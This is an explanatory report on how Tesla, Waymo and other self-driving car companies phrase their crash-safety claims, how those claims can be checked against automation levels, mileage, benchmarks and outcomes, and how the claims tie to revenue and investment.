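# Self-driving cars as a business: what companies claim about safety and how the claims are checked

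## What counts as self-driving, and what a safety claim consists of

A self-driving car is a car in which software does some or all of the driving. The main sellers of the technology are carmakers, which sell software that helps car owners drive, and robotaxi companies, which sell rides in cars with nobody at the wheel. Both tell the public that their technology crashes much less often than people do. To judge that claim, a reader needs to know how much of the driving the software did and how the crash figure was calculated, details that rarely fit into an advertisement.

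Most of the industry uses a standard from SAE International, an association of engineers. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) lists "self-driving" among the terms to avoid. People apply the word to cars with no driver present, to cars whose occupants are not driving, and to cars in which software does any part of the driving, so it can describe both an empty taxi and a family car with good cruise control. The standard instead sorts features into levels from 0 to 5, according to how the person and the software divide the driving.

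### Who watches the road

SAE defines driving as steering, controlling speed, and noticing and responding to events on the road. Level 1 software handles either the steering or the speed. Level 2 software, usually called driver assistance, handles both but cannot recognise or respond to some events, so a human driver has to watch the road constantly and step in when needed. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, gives the rule of thumb that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving. Tesla's main software product is Level 2. In *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page for owners, Tesla writes that the software "can drive your Tesla vehicle almost anywhere" under supervision, and also that it does not replace the driver or make the car fully autonomous.

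At Level 3, conditional automation, the software also watches the road. The person in the driver's seat may look away but must be ready to take over when the car requests it, for instance when a freeway traffic jam clears. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, describes such cars as very rare.

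A Level 4, or driverless, system doesn't need a person ready to take over. If something breaks, or the car is about to leave the conditions it can handle, the software itself brings the car to a safe stop, perhaps on the shoulder of the road. Engineers call those conditions (certain streets, speeds and weather) the operational design domain. A Level 5 car would have no such limits, but none exists.

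A crash statistic measures different things depending on how the human and the software divide the driving. When the driver's seat is empty, crashes reflect the software's driving. With driver assistance, they reflect the human and the software together, and the two are hard to separate afterwards. Suppose one company's software would crash every 10,000 miles if left alone, and its drivers catch 99 out of 100 of its mistakes. Another company's software would crash every 100,000 miles, and its drivers catch 9 out of 10. Both fleets would have one crash per million miles, although the first company's software would crash ten times as often on its own. How well drivers supervise also varies. IIHS points out that supervising is monotonous, that attention flags, and that many drivers trust the software too much.

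Manufacturers assign automation levels themselves, so the level printed in a brochure doesn't settle whether a car counts as self-driving. SAE International says that no set of tests can verify a level, which describes what the designers intend the feature to do. A Level 4 car on a test drive therefore remains Level 4 even when an employee at the wheel is correcting its mistakes. A higher level doesn't imply a harder driving task either, since airport shuttles on closed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades. To interpret a crash record, one needs to know where the car was driving and whether anybody was supervising it.

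### The companies, and the people behind the cars

Four companies come up repeatedly in this report. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, sells driverless taxi rides. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported that Waymo served 14 cities in September 2026. Tesla sells electric cars, the driver-assistance software described above and, since June 2025, robotaxi rides, first in Austin and later in other cities. Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi company. California suspended its driverless cars in 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024. Zoox is Amazon's robotaxi unit.

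Robotaxi companies often start with a safety monitor, an employee who rides in the car and can intervene. Tesla's Austin service opened with about a dozen cars and a monitor in each, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). For statistical purposes, a monitored robotaxi resembles driver assistance, since a person may have prevented some crashes that the software would have caused. Outsiders can't tell how many, and Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles, noted that there was no data on this for the early Austin cars. Tesla has since removed most of the monitors, according to Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*.

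A remote driver operates the car from elsewhere, while a remote assistant only supplies information or advice and the software keeps driving. Waymo describes its remote staff as assistants whom the car can contact in unusual situations, and cites an outside audit in support. The distinction affects the car's automation level as well as its crash statistics. Under SAE's definitions, a system that sometimes relies on a remote person to take over when it fails belongs at Level 3. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the pseudonymous critic Motorhead (2026) raises this point against Tesla, whose remote operators intervened in five of the robotaxi cases in federal crash reports. Even on Waymo's description, crediting its crash rate to "software alone" is slightly generous, because the rate also reflects any remote help the software received.

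### The four parts of a safety claim

Waymo's researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported that the company's cars had 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. The cars had covered 7.14 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles up to October 2023. A safety claim like this depends on four choices: which crashes to count, over how many miles, against which human drivers, and for which outcome. Changing any of them can change the result a good deal.

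Kusano and colleagues took Waymo's crashes from reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Since 2021, the agency's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automation. For several years, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot counted. Human drivers generally have to report only crashes that cause injury or more than about $1,000 in damage, and they often don't report those. IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged and judged that a person would probably have reported only 22 percent of them to the police. Comparing the raw count with police records would therefore make the robotaxis look far worse than they are.

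A company can also choose which incidents to count in a way that favours it. In July 2026 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with no "notable" incident. Its head of AI software said that in any reported incidents other road users had hit stationary Teslas, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. That may be accurate, but human crash statistics include crashes in which someone hit a stationary vehicle, and so do Waymo's figures, which cover every crash regardless of fault.

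**How many miles.** Dividing the number of crashes by the miles driven, or exposure, gives a crash rate. The fewer the miles, the more the rate could be due to chance. At the rate Waymo gives for human drivers in Austin, people would have had about 1.2 injury crashes over Tesla's 380,000 miles, with roughly a three-in-ten chance of having none. A clean record over so few miles therefore proves little. Waymo's early rate of 0.41 injury crashes per million miles also rested on little data, about three crashes in 7.14 million miles. By June 2026 the company had 271.3 million such miles, and its rate had risen to 0.67, against 3.77 for human drivers. This comparison is less favorable to Waymo than the early one, but it rests on far more data.

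It also matters whether anyone is in the car. Waymo calls its driverless miles "rider-only", which suggests a passenger, but *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found from state data that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives carry none. This could lower its injury rate relative to that of human-driven cars, which always have at least one person inside who could be hurt. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether anyone is aboard, are down by about as much as injuries. This is a good reply, but it doesn't rule out some effect on the injury rate.

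Some companies publish no driverless mileage. IIHS identified 50 crashes of Cruise vehicles and 10 of Zoox vehicles that a person would probably have reported, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company.

Human crash rates vary by place, so a safety claim depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. In Waymo's figures, which are adjusted for unreported crashes, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A robotaxi with one injury crash per million miles would have 49 percent fewer than human drivers in Phoenix and 85 percent fewer than those in San Francisco. Waymo therefore compares its cars with drivers in the same areas and advises against using a national average. Tesla uses a national average, along with a comparison to manually driven Teslas.

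Each of these benchmarks is an average that includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers. Many people would rather know how a robotaxi compares with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo uses a model of such a driver in some of its other research, but cannot turn it into a human crash rate because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

**Which outcome.** Severity is the easiest of the four choices to overlook. IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. Both figures describe the same cars over the same miles. A company that quotes only the larger figure is accurate, but its customers may well take it to cover crashes in general. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths, probably the outcome people care about most, because it has not yet driven enough miles to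 detect a difference.

### From a rate to a slogan

Companies rarely advertise two rates side by side. They divide one by the other. Let r be the rate ratio, the company's crash rate divided by the human one:

r = company's crash rate ÷ human crash rate

The reduction is then 1 − r, and the multiple is 1/r. For the early Waymo result, r is 0.41 ÷ 2.80, or about 0.15, so the reduction is 85 percent and the multiple is a little under seven. "85 percent fewer injury crashes" and "about seven times safer" are the same claim if "safer" refers only to injury crashes.

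A percentage reduction and a multiple give different impressions of the same result, and the difference grows as the self-driving crash rate falls relative to the human one. An 80 percent reduction is equivalent to a multiple of 5, a 90 percent reduction to 10, and a 95 percent reduction to 20. Moving from 90 to 95 percent prevents five more of every hundred crashes that human drivers would have had, but it doubles the multiple a company can advertise.

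Some companies give miles per crash, the inverse of the crash rate. Two such figures should be compared by dividing, not subtracting. In an example Waymo quotes from a checklist of research practices, one system drives 1 million miles per crash against a human 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a human 250,000. Both lead by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25 percent fewer crashes per mile than its human benchmark and the second has 50 percent fewer. According to Electrek, Tesla reports its results in this form, with one major collision per 5.3 million miles under supervised Full Self-Driving and one per 660,000 for the average American driver, a ratio of about eight. That ratio is meaningful only if both figures count the same sort of crash, and Tesla's critics say they do not.

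### Three different questions

People arguing about self-driving cars often fail to separate whether the technology works, whether it is safer than human drivers, and whether a company has published enough to support its claims.

There is little doubt that Waymo's self-driving cars work in the places the company serves. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to state figures that Hubbard reports. A ride count doesn't show how often human drivers would have crashed on the same trips, so it can't establish whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

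That comparison needs all four parts of the claim to match, and careful people have disagreed about whether they do. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in Fortune (2026) in February, wrote that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human one. In July the president of IIHS concluded that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". These statements conflict less than they seem to, because Zipper was writing about equivalent trips, while IIHS compared Waymo with everyone driving in the same locations, which is a looser match. Neither statement addresses whether the cars are safe enough to be on the road, which Waymo judges separately before it releases new software.

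Whether a company has supported a safety claim depends on what outsiders can check. Zoox's cars may well crash less often than human drivers, but nobody outside the company can calculate their crash rate without the mileage. If Zoox advertised its cars as safer than people, the claim would be unsupported even if it were true.

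## How companies phrase their safety claims

Waymo and Tesla publish far more about their safety than Zoox does, and they phrase their claims in the same few ways. Outsiders with the crash data can check some of these claims. Others are forecasts, which can't be tested yet, and some are slogans too vague to be true or false.

### Multiples and percentages

In November 2025 Tesla posted on X that with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged, "you're 7x less likely to be involved in an accident". Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) gives the figures behind the post. There were 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles, or one per 5.1 million miles, compared with one per 699,000 miles for the average American driver. The first distance is about seven times the second.

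Tesla's post promised fewer accidents, but the company counted only major collisions, roughly those in which an airbag deployed. The post also made that promise to "you", although the data showed a difference between two groups, and an individual reader may already drive carefully in a fairly new car.

In *Article 39*, a summary of its evidence for European regulators, Tesla makes a narrower comparison. It reports 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, a reduction by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2. Both results can be correct, because the baseline changed from the average American vehicle to a Tesla with modern safety equipment. Tesla advertises the comparison with the average American vehicle, even though it calls the one within its own fleet the "most direct and statistically valid."

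Tesla's executives have made even larger claims. Its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said in July 2025 that a car on FSD was "10x safer", according to a Reuters investigation published in May 2026. The chair of the board repeated the figure at the November shareholder meeting, where chief executive Elon Musk showed a chart that read "85% less crashes". Ten times safer means 90 percent fewer crashes, so the two figures given at the meeting did not match. Reuters found that comparing different types of crash had inflated the "10x" figure about threefold.

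Waymo usually states which outcome a percentage refers to, which makes its claims easier to check. It has also started to add multiples. In September 2026 Waymo announced "95% fewer (20x fewer)" crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Its cars had three such crashes, and it estimated that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The "20x" figure is the most striking of Waymo's results, but it is also among the most sensitive to chance. With one more crash, the multiple would have dropped below 15, while the reduction would still have been 93 percent.

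### Mileage and human lifetimes

In March, Waymo (2026) described its 170 million driverless miles as the equivalent of 200 human lifetimes of driving. By September the company had passed 270 million miles, which it described as "300 human lifetimes" and more than 110,000 times the length of Route 66. These statements about exposure, or how far the cars have driven, are easy to verify but contain no information about crashes.

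By Waymo's figures, a lifetime of driving is about 900,000 miles, which is short compared with the distance between fatal crashes. American drivers cover around 80 million miles for every death, a figure that Zipper (2026) uses in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* to question Waymo's record. At that rate, average drivers would have about one death in 90 lifetimes of driving, and three or four in 300. Three hundred lifetimes is therefore a small sample for deaths, though it is a large one for minor crashes.

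Companies don't always make clear which miles they are counting. In its blog posts, Waymo converts road miles into lifetimes, but on its data page it credits its software with "hundreds of human lifetimes" of experience on the road and in simulation combined. Simulated driving may well improve the software, but it can't injure anyone, so Waymo is right to leave it out of its crash rates.

In *Testimony of Lars Moravy* (2026), Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering told a Senate committee that the company had trained its driverless robotaxi software on more than 6.5 billion miles of real-world driving. That training was based on data from supervised FSD, with a person watching the road. The total is evidence of how much data Tesla has, but it doesn't measure how the cars perform when nobody is watching.

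### Injuries avoided and lives saved

On September 24, 2026, Waymo announced that "at least 841 people avoided injuries they otherwise would have sustained" in a crash, and called the data "unequivocal". The number is an estimate, so nobody can identify these people. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 1,023 crashes with injuries over the miles they drove, and they had about 182. The difference is 841 crashes, and Waymo says in a footnote that it assumes at least one injured person per crash.

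The figure of 841 is a central estimate that could be too high or too low, so "at least" wrongly presents it as a minimum, even though an injury crash injures somebody by definition. Nearly a third of the human crashes in the calculation appear in no police record. Waymo adds them based on a federal estimate of unreported injury crashes, and acknowledges that the estimate's margin of error is hard to determine. Some of the 182 crashes that did happen may also have hurt several people, which would shrink the difference in people injured even if the difference in crashes were exact.

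The best argument against the headline is on Waymo's own data page. The company explains there that nobody can calculate a rate of injured people from the federal crash reports, because they record only the worst injury in each crash and not the number of people hurt. This is one reason it gives for counting crashed vehicles. Three months before the headline, Waymo (2026) kept closer to the data and reported an estimated 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. John Scanlon, a Waymo safety researcher, told Reuters, "We've got to be really careful with the language we use." The reduction in injury crashes is large enough that Waymo did not need to convert it into a number of people.

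Tesla phrases its safety claim as a forecast. According to Reuters, the company says its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software could save more than 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries each year. The Miami Herald's *Tesla Says FSD Is Safer, But Its Numbers Tell A Messier Story* reports that Tesla has used the same figures to seek approval for the software in Sweden.

Tesla is in effect predicting that its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software would prevent about four in five of the almost 40,000 deaths on American roads each year. It assumes that an FSD-equipped Tesla replaces every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that each Tesla is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces. Some of the traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted called the resulting figures meaningless. Teslas are not going to replace all the trucks that haul the country's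 freight, and a motorcyclist would be much safer in a car whoever was driving it.

The forecast is also not based on data about deaths. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla's safety report gives no separate figure for fatalities. Tesla can count collisions in which airbags went off, but deaths may not fall by the same proportion as those collisions.

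In *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety*, a post about its older driver-assistance software, Tesla cited "incontrovertible data that shows it is saving lives" and called it "morally indefensible" not to offer the software more widely. The first evidence it listed was the number of miles per crash in late 2022, which does not measure lives saved. Waymo makes no numerical claim about lives.

### The argument from human error

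A company can also argue for its cars without using its own crash data, by pointing to how badly people drive. Moravy told the senators that Tesla's vision was "a future where AVs eliminate human error" and called human error the leading cause of traffic deaths. General Motors promoted self-driving cars as a key part of reaching "zero crashes", according to Claims Journal's *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study’s Low Estimate of Crash Prevention* (2020).

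People who make this argument usually say that human error causes 94 percent of crashes, so cars without human drivers will have only the remaining 6 percent. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Driving*, a German research organisation's guide to myths about the technology, describes how people turn this into the claim that self-driving cars will be almost 20 times safer.

The 94 percent figure comes from an NHTSA fact sheet, *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015). Between 2005 and 2007, investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes, which NHTSA weighted to represent about 2.2 million. For each crash they normally recorded a single "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. They assigned it to a driver in 94 percent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 percent and to the road or weather in 2 percent, and could not determine it in the rest. NHTSA warned that the critical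 reason is often just the last failure in a chain of events and is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash".

A driver might come over a hill too fast on worn tires and hit a line of cars waiting at a badly placed junction. An investigator who can enter only one critical reason will probably enter the driver's speed. Better tires or a different junction might also have prevented the crash, but neither the tires nor the junction would appear in the statistic. The investigators also inspected the vehicles only from the outside, so they would have missed many mechanical faults.

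NHTSA then ignored its own warning and wrote on a web page promoting automated vehicles that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error". In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the federal National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, called this "dangerous" because it "relieves everybody else of responsibility", as TTNews' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading* reported. NHTSA removed the sentence that month, according to *Statistically Significant*, a history of the figure by the law firm Nelson Law.

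Even a correct figure for human error would not predict how often driverless cars crash. Smith (2013), in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, accepted that people contribute to about 90 percent of crashes, but noted that automation moves some of the error from the driver to the designer. Zipper lists mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, such as driving through an active crime scene where police had their guns drawn, or freezing at intersections when a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights. A survey of human drivers doesn't record such errors, so it can't predict how often software will make them.

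Some human errors are choices, and software can make the same ones. In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (2020), IIHS researchers Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby used the same federal survey to estimate which crashes could still happen if every vehicle drove itself. They assumed that the vehicles had perfect sensors and could not be drunk or asleep, but otherwise took the same risks as people. These vehicles would avoid the 23 percent of crashes that involved only a failure to notice something, and the 10 percent that involved an incapacitated driver. The other two-thirds could still happen. Many of them involved bad decisions such as speeding, and others involved clumsy manoeuvres or wrong guesses about what another road user would do.

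PAVE (2020), a coalition that includes self-driving companies, objected on the day IIHS announced the results. It argued that engineers can program a car never to speed or break traffic laws, behaviour that the study linked to 38 percent of crashes. Adding those crashes to the third that IIHS considered avoidable brings the avoidable share to 72 percent. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor then at Duke University, thought that even a third was an overestimate.

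Waymo's results since then have been closer to PAVE's estimate. In 2026, IIHS itself found a 68 percent reduction, just short of that estimate. The comparison is rough because the 2020 study covered more serious crashes and assumed that no human drivers remained on the road. But Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit, which is the condition PAVE set.

Former Tesla employees who reviewed video from customers' cars told Reuters that speeding was common. One said that after Tesla introduced a more aggressive "Mad Max" mode, cars regularly went 20 to 30 miles per hour over the limit. The claim that human error causes 94 percent of crashes doesn't show how much of that error a self-driving car removes, because that depends on how its maker programmed it.

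### Names that promise too much

In 2020 the researcher Liza Dixon coined the word "autonowashing", modelled on "greenwashing", for marketing that makes a vehicle seem to need less human supervision than it does. A product name can give this impression even if the company makes no false claim about crashes.

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is a Level 2 driver assistance system, but "Supervised" is the only word in the name that indicates this. Moravy's testimony uses "Full Self-Driving (Unsupervised)" for the Level 4 software in Tesla's robotaxis. The names differ by only two letters, although a driver must supervise the first system and not the second.

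The shared name also makes it easy to present evidence about one product as evidence about the other. Moravy gave the committee the crash figures for supervised FSD and said they had already demonstrated how much safer roads could be with "automated driving systems", a term engineers normally reserve for software that does all of the driving. He also cited an insurer's decision to cut its per-mile rates by about half when FSD is engaged as independent validation of "autonomous driving", although drivers who get that discount still have to supervise the car.

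Tesla's executives exaggerate further when they sell the product. Taneja told investors in July 2025 that at $99 a month FSD was "like you're getting a personal chauffeur". But FSD users have to watch the road and be ready to take the wheel, which someone with a chauffeur doesn't. Musk has also spoken of a Tesla "robotaxi service" in the San Francisco Bay Area, though its permit required a human driver when Reuters reported on it.

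A misleading name matters more when the company also uses a misleading statistic. In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained to NHTSA about the name of Tesla's FSD and the claims that it is seven or ten times safer. They warned that such statistics can lead drivers to rely on the software too much (Senator Markey's office, 2026). A California judge had already ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot was deceptive.

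### Promises with dates

A forecast that includes a date can be proven wrong. Reuters found that Musk has promised investors full autonomy every year for a decade, and the deadlines for several of the more specific promises have passed.

| When Musk made it | The promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Robotaxis operating in 2020 | The first service opened in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car |
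| July 2025 | A robotaxi service covering half the US population by the end of 2025 | In May 2026 Tesla had about 50 robotaxis in Austin and a patchy service in Dallas and Houston |
| November 2025 | Permission to text while using FSD, within "the next month or two" | Tesla had not given it six months later |
| January 2026 | A fleet of 500 robotaxis that would "double every month" | Reuters found the starting figure false; doubling from it would have meant 8,000 cars by May |

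The earliest of these comes from TTNews' *Study*, an Associated Press report of June 2020. By then Musk had already moved the date for Tesla's robotaxis to early 2021 and added human monitors. Waymo and Cruise were late too. Both had pledged large driverless taxi services by about the same time, but postponed them when the industry pulled back after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Waymo has since launched its service. Tesla now also runs some robotaxis without monitors, so its 2019 promise proved feasible, though the date was wrong.

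Musk's promise about texting is harder to excuse. He told shareholders that Tesla would look closely at the safety statistics and then "allow you to text and drive, essentially". Three months later, Moravy told the Senate that a driver who reads a text at 55 miles per hour covers the length of a football field effectively blind. Moravy was describing ordinary driving, but a driver supervising FSD also has to see the road.

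All this time, Tesla has stated in the small print on its website that drivers must supervise the features they can use today, and that these features don't turn the car into a self-driving one. When people have sued it over serious crashes, the company has often pointed to warnings like this one in its defence. Musk's promises are about what Tesla hopes to supply later through a software update, so customers who pay for FSD because of them are still responsible for supervising the car they get now.

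## How safety claims bring in revenue and investment

Tesla and Waymo would both lose customers if the public thought self-driving technology was dangerous, and both are spending heavily on growth that has not yet paid for itself. Where their money comes from, and how much of it depends on people believing a safety claim, helps show whether self-driving is mainly a selling point.

### What Tesla earns from Full Self-Driving

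Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors in July 2025 that a car on FSD was "10x safer" when explaining why sales would grow, Reuters reported. He gave the price as $99 a month. The comparison behind "10x" was flawed, but subscriptions have grown since. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists 950,000 active subscriptions in mid-2025 and 1.48 million a year later. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's third-quarter results, gives a total of 1.74 million by the end of September 2026. More than 75 percent of the new cars Tesla delivered in North America that quarter came with a subscription.

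This growth doesn't show that the safety claim worked, because over the same period Tesla also improved the software, won approval in several European countries and persuaded more buyers to subscribe when they ordered the car. But Musk said on Tesla's results call in July 2026 that many customers were in effect buying FSD "with a car attached". If he is right, anything that persuades people to trust the software also helps sell cars.

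Tesla doesn't report FSD revenue separately. The nearest published figure is for deferred revenue, money that customers paid up front for things Tesla supplies later. Tesla counted $956 million of this money as earned in 2025, down from $1,188 million in 2024, according to *Revenue Recognition*, a note to its 2025 accounts. Those sums also cover internet connectivity, free charging and software updates, and probably leave out most monthly fees, which Tesla earns as they come in.

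As another rough estimate, Tesla would collect about $517 million a quarter if all 1.74 million subscribers paid $99 a month. The true figure is lower, because Tesla's count includes people who bought the software outright and no longer pay. *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $28.05 billion, so even $517 million would be under 2 percent of the total.

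FSD matters more to profit than to revenue, since supplying the software to one more car costs Tesla little. Tesla's operating profit for the quarter was only $718 million. A year earlier, the company had said a decline in FSD revenue was one reason for a 40 percent fall in operating profit, according to WardsAuto. Subscriptions rose in that quarter too. Revenue can fall while subscriptions rise because Tesla doesn't count part of an up-front payment as revenue until it delivers the features.

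### What investors are paying for

Tesla's owners have far more money at stake in the share price than in the subscriptions. Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 3.95 billion shares in mid-October 2026. At $386.47 a share, the price when Tesla announced its results, the company was worth about $1.53 trillion. It had earned about $3.2 billion over the previous four quarters, so investors were paying roughly 475 times a year's profit.

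Most of Tesla's market value depends on what investors expect the company to become. Thirty times profit would be a generous price for a carmaker. At that price, plus its $45 billion of cash and short-term investments, Tesla would be worth about $140 billion, less than a tenth of its market value. Tesla's profit is arguably low because it spends so much on future products, but counting all its research and development spending as profit would raise the total only to about $410 billion, just over a quarter of the market value.

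It is impossible to calculate how much of that expectation depends on self-driving, because Tesla is also promising humanoid robots and has a growing battery business. Reuters describes safe self-driving at scale as a central promise behind the valuation. Musk said in a 2022 interview that solving self-driving was the difference between Tesla being worth a lot of money and being worth basically nothing. He has since put more emphasis on robots, so less of the valuation may now depend on self-driving.

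A safety claim that raised Tesla's share price by 1 percent would add about $15 billion to its market value. That is more than today's FSD subscribers would pay in seven years, even if all of them paid monthly. Tesla may therefore gain more when investors believe its claims about FSD than when drivers do. Taneja made his claim to investors, on an earnings call.

Musk's own pay depends on both investors and customers. In November 2025 shareholders approved an award of up to $1 trillion in Tesla stock. The award has twelve parts, according to the proxy statement Tesla sent shareholders before the vote. To earn each part, Musk has to meet a target for Tesla's market value and a target for its operations. The market value targets range from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion. The operating targets include 10 million active FSD subscriptions and 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation. Musk can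 earn some of the award without meeting either of these two targets, but he needs both for the full amount.

Tesla has about a sixth of the 10 million subscriptions it needs. It would reach 10 million in about three and a half years if subscriptions kept growing by 67 percent a year, as they did in the year to September 2026. It would take about eight years if Tesla kept adding 260,000 a quarter. Tesla is much further from its robotaxi target, as it had only about 50 robotaxis in Austin in May.

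Subscriptions to FSD (Supervised), the version Tesla sells now, count toward the award. It requires the driver to watch the road on every trip, but a subscription to it counts as much as one to a version that drives itself. Musk would therefore benefit from a persuasive safety claim about supervised FSD even if Tesla never delivered the unsupervised version.

### Why Waymo's growth depends on its safety record

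Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025 and was providing more than 400,000 a week by February 2026, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The weekly total must be higher now, since California's figures for September work out to about 357,000 driverless rides a week in that state alone. In February the company raised $16 billion from Alphabet and outside investors, at a valuation of $126 billion.

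Waymo still loses a great deal of money. Alphabet reports Waymo's results as part of Other Bets, a division that also contains smaller businesses. Other Bets lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier, on revenue of $372 million. Even if all that revenue came from Waymo, the February valuation would be about 85 times a year's sales, so Waymo's investors are also paying mostly for growth.

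In October Waymo borrowed $5 billion, its first loan. Dina (2026) writes in *'Complement our equity financing with debt'* that it had first sought a little over $3 billion. The interest rate is reportedly 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark, and that margin alone comes to more than $260 million a year. The lenders' decision is somewhat better evidence about the business than a high share price. Even a small chance that Waymo takes over the taxi trade may justify buying shares, because the gain would be so large, whereas a lender gets only the agreed interest and so has more reason to worry about what could go wrong. However, Alphabet's wealth may have reassured the lenders, whatever they thought of Waymo.

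Waymo plans to use some of the loan to expand its fleet from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It needs permission to run them. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles licenses cars to operate without a human driver, and the Public Utilities Commission licenses the company to charge for rides. If either agency stopped the service, Waymo would lose about 1.5 million rides a month, based on September's volume.

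Federal regulators can also intervene, and NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses. Abroad, Waymo has announced services in London, Tokyo, Munich and Singapore, where it has no local record to help it persuade authorities. When it announced a partnership with the insurer Allianz Partners, Waymo described insurance, claims handling and safety research as the "foundation" it needs to expand across Europe.

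A strong safety record doesn't guarantee permission to operate. Growth also makes the record harder to defend in public, because news reports and regulators' investigations usually begin with individual crashes. If Waymo's fleet grows fivefold and each car drives as much as before, it will have five times as many crashes at the same crash rate.

Tesla needs approval for FSD too, at least in Europe. By October 2026 it could offer the software in nine European Union countries. Tesla reports "elevated interest in our vehicles" where regulators have approved FSD, so the safety evidence it gives officials can help it sell cars as well as software.

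### Three versions of the marketing charge

People who call self-driving a marketing strategy may mean that the technology is a pretence, that it is real but companies sell it on promises they haven't kept, or only that companies use a real safety record to attract customers. The evidence supports these accusations to different degrees.

Waymo's paid service is the best evidence that self-driving technology is real. It provides 1.5 million rides a month in California with nobody in the driver's seat, which would be very hard to stage. Tesla's robotaxis had also driven nearly 2 million miles unsupervised by the end of September, 苏 reports.

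General Motors put more than $10 billion into Cruise after buying it in 2016, which suggests that it meant to run a taxi service. A company is unlikely to spend that much on robotaxis just to make its other cars look modern. In 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless cars after a serious crash and a dispute over what the company told regulators. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and moved the work into driver assistance for its own cars. GM's spending doesn't prove that Cruise's cars were safe or that the business could ever have made money.

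The charge of pretence is more plausible for some of Tesla's demonstrations. At a film studio near Los Angeles in October 2024, Musk showed investors and fans about 20 prototypes of the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel. Former employees told Reuters that staff had tested the cars on the route from 6 p.m. until dawn every night for weeks, and had spent hundreds of hours labelling curbs and road markings in video footage. They described similar work before the Austin launch, when the department doubled to about 300 people. Musk had told investors that Tesla's approach did not need detailed local maps.

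The cars at Tesla's studio demonstration drove themselves, but the audience couldn't tell how much of the performance depended on preparing the route. Waymo also maps a city in detail before it starts a service there, and says so. Tesla's demonstration was misleading mainly because Musk was telling investors that the same software would soon work anywhere.

Tesla has sold self-driving on promises it hasn't kept. Some owners of cars with its older computer, Hardware 3, paid for Full Self-Driving (FSD) years ago, expecting their cars to become autonomous. Tesla has begun sending them a "lite" version of its newer software, which they still have to supervise. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reports that on the October 2026 call the company promised unsupervised FSD in customers' cars the following year, but passed over one of the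 five most popular shareholder questions, which was about upgrades for Hardware 3 cars.

Tesla's accounts also show about $3.9 billion of deferred revenue at the end of 2025, which customers had paid in advance for FSD, connectivity, charging and updates. Much of this was ordinary prepayment for ongoing services, but the FSD part was for software features Tesla had yet to deliver.

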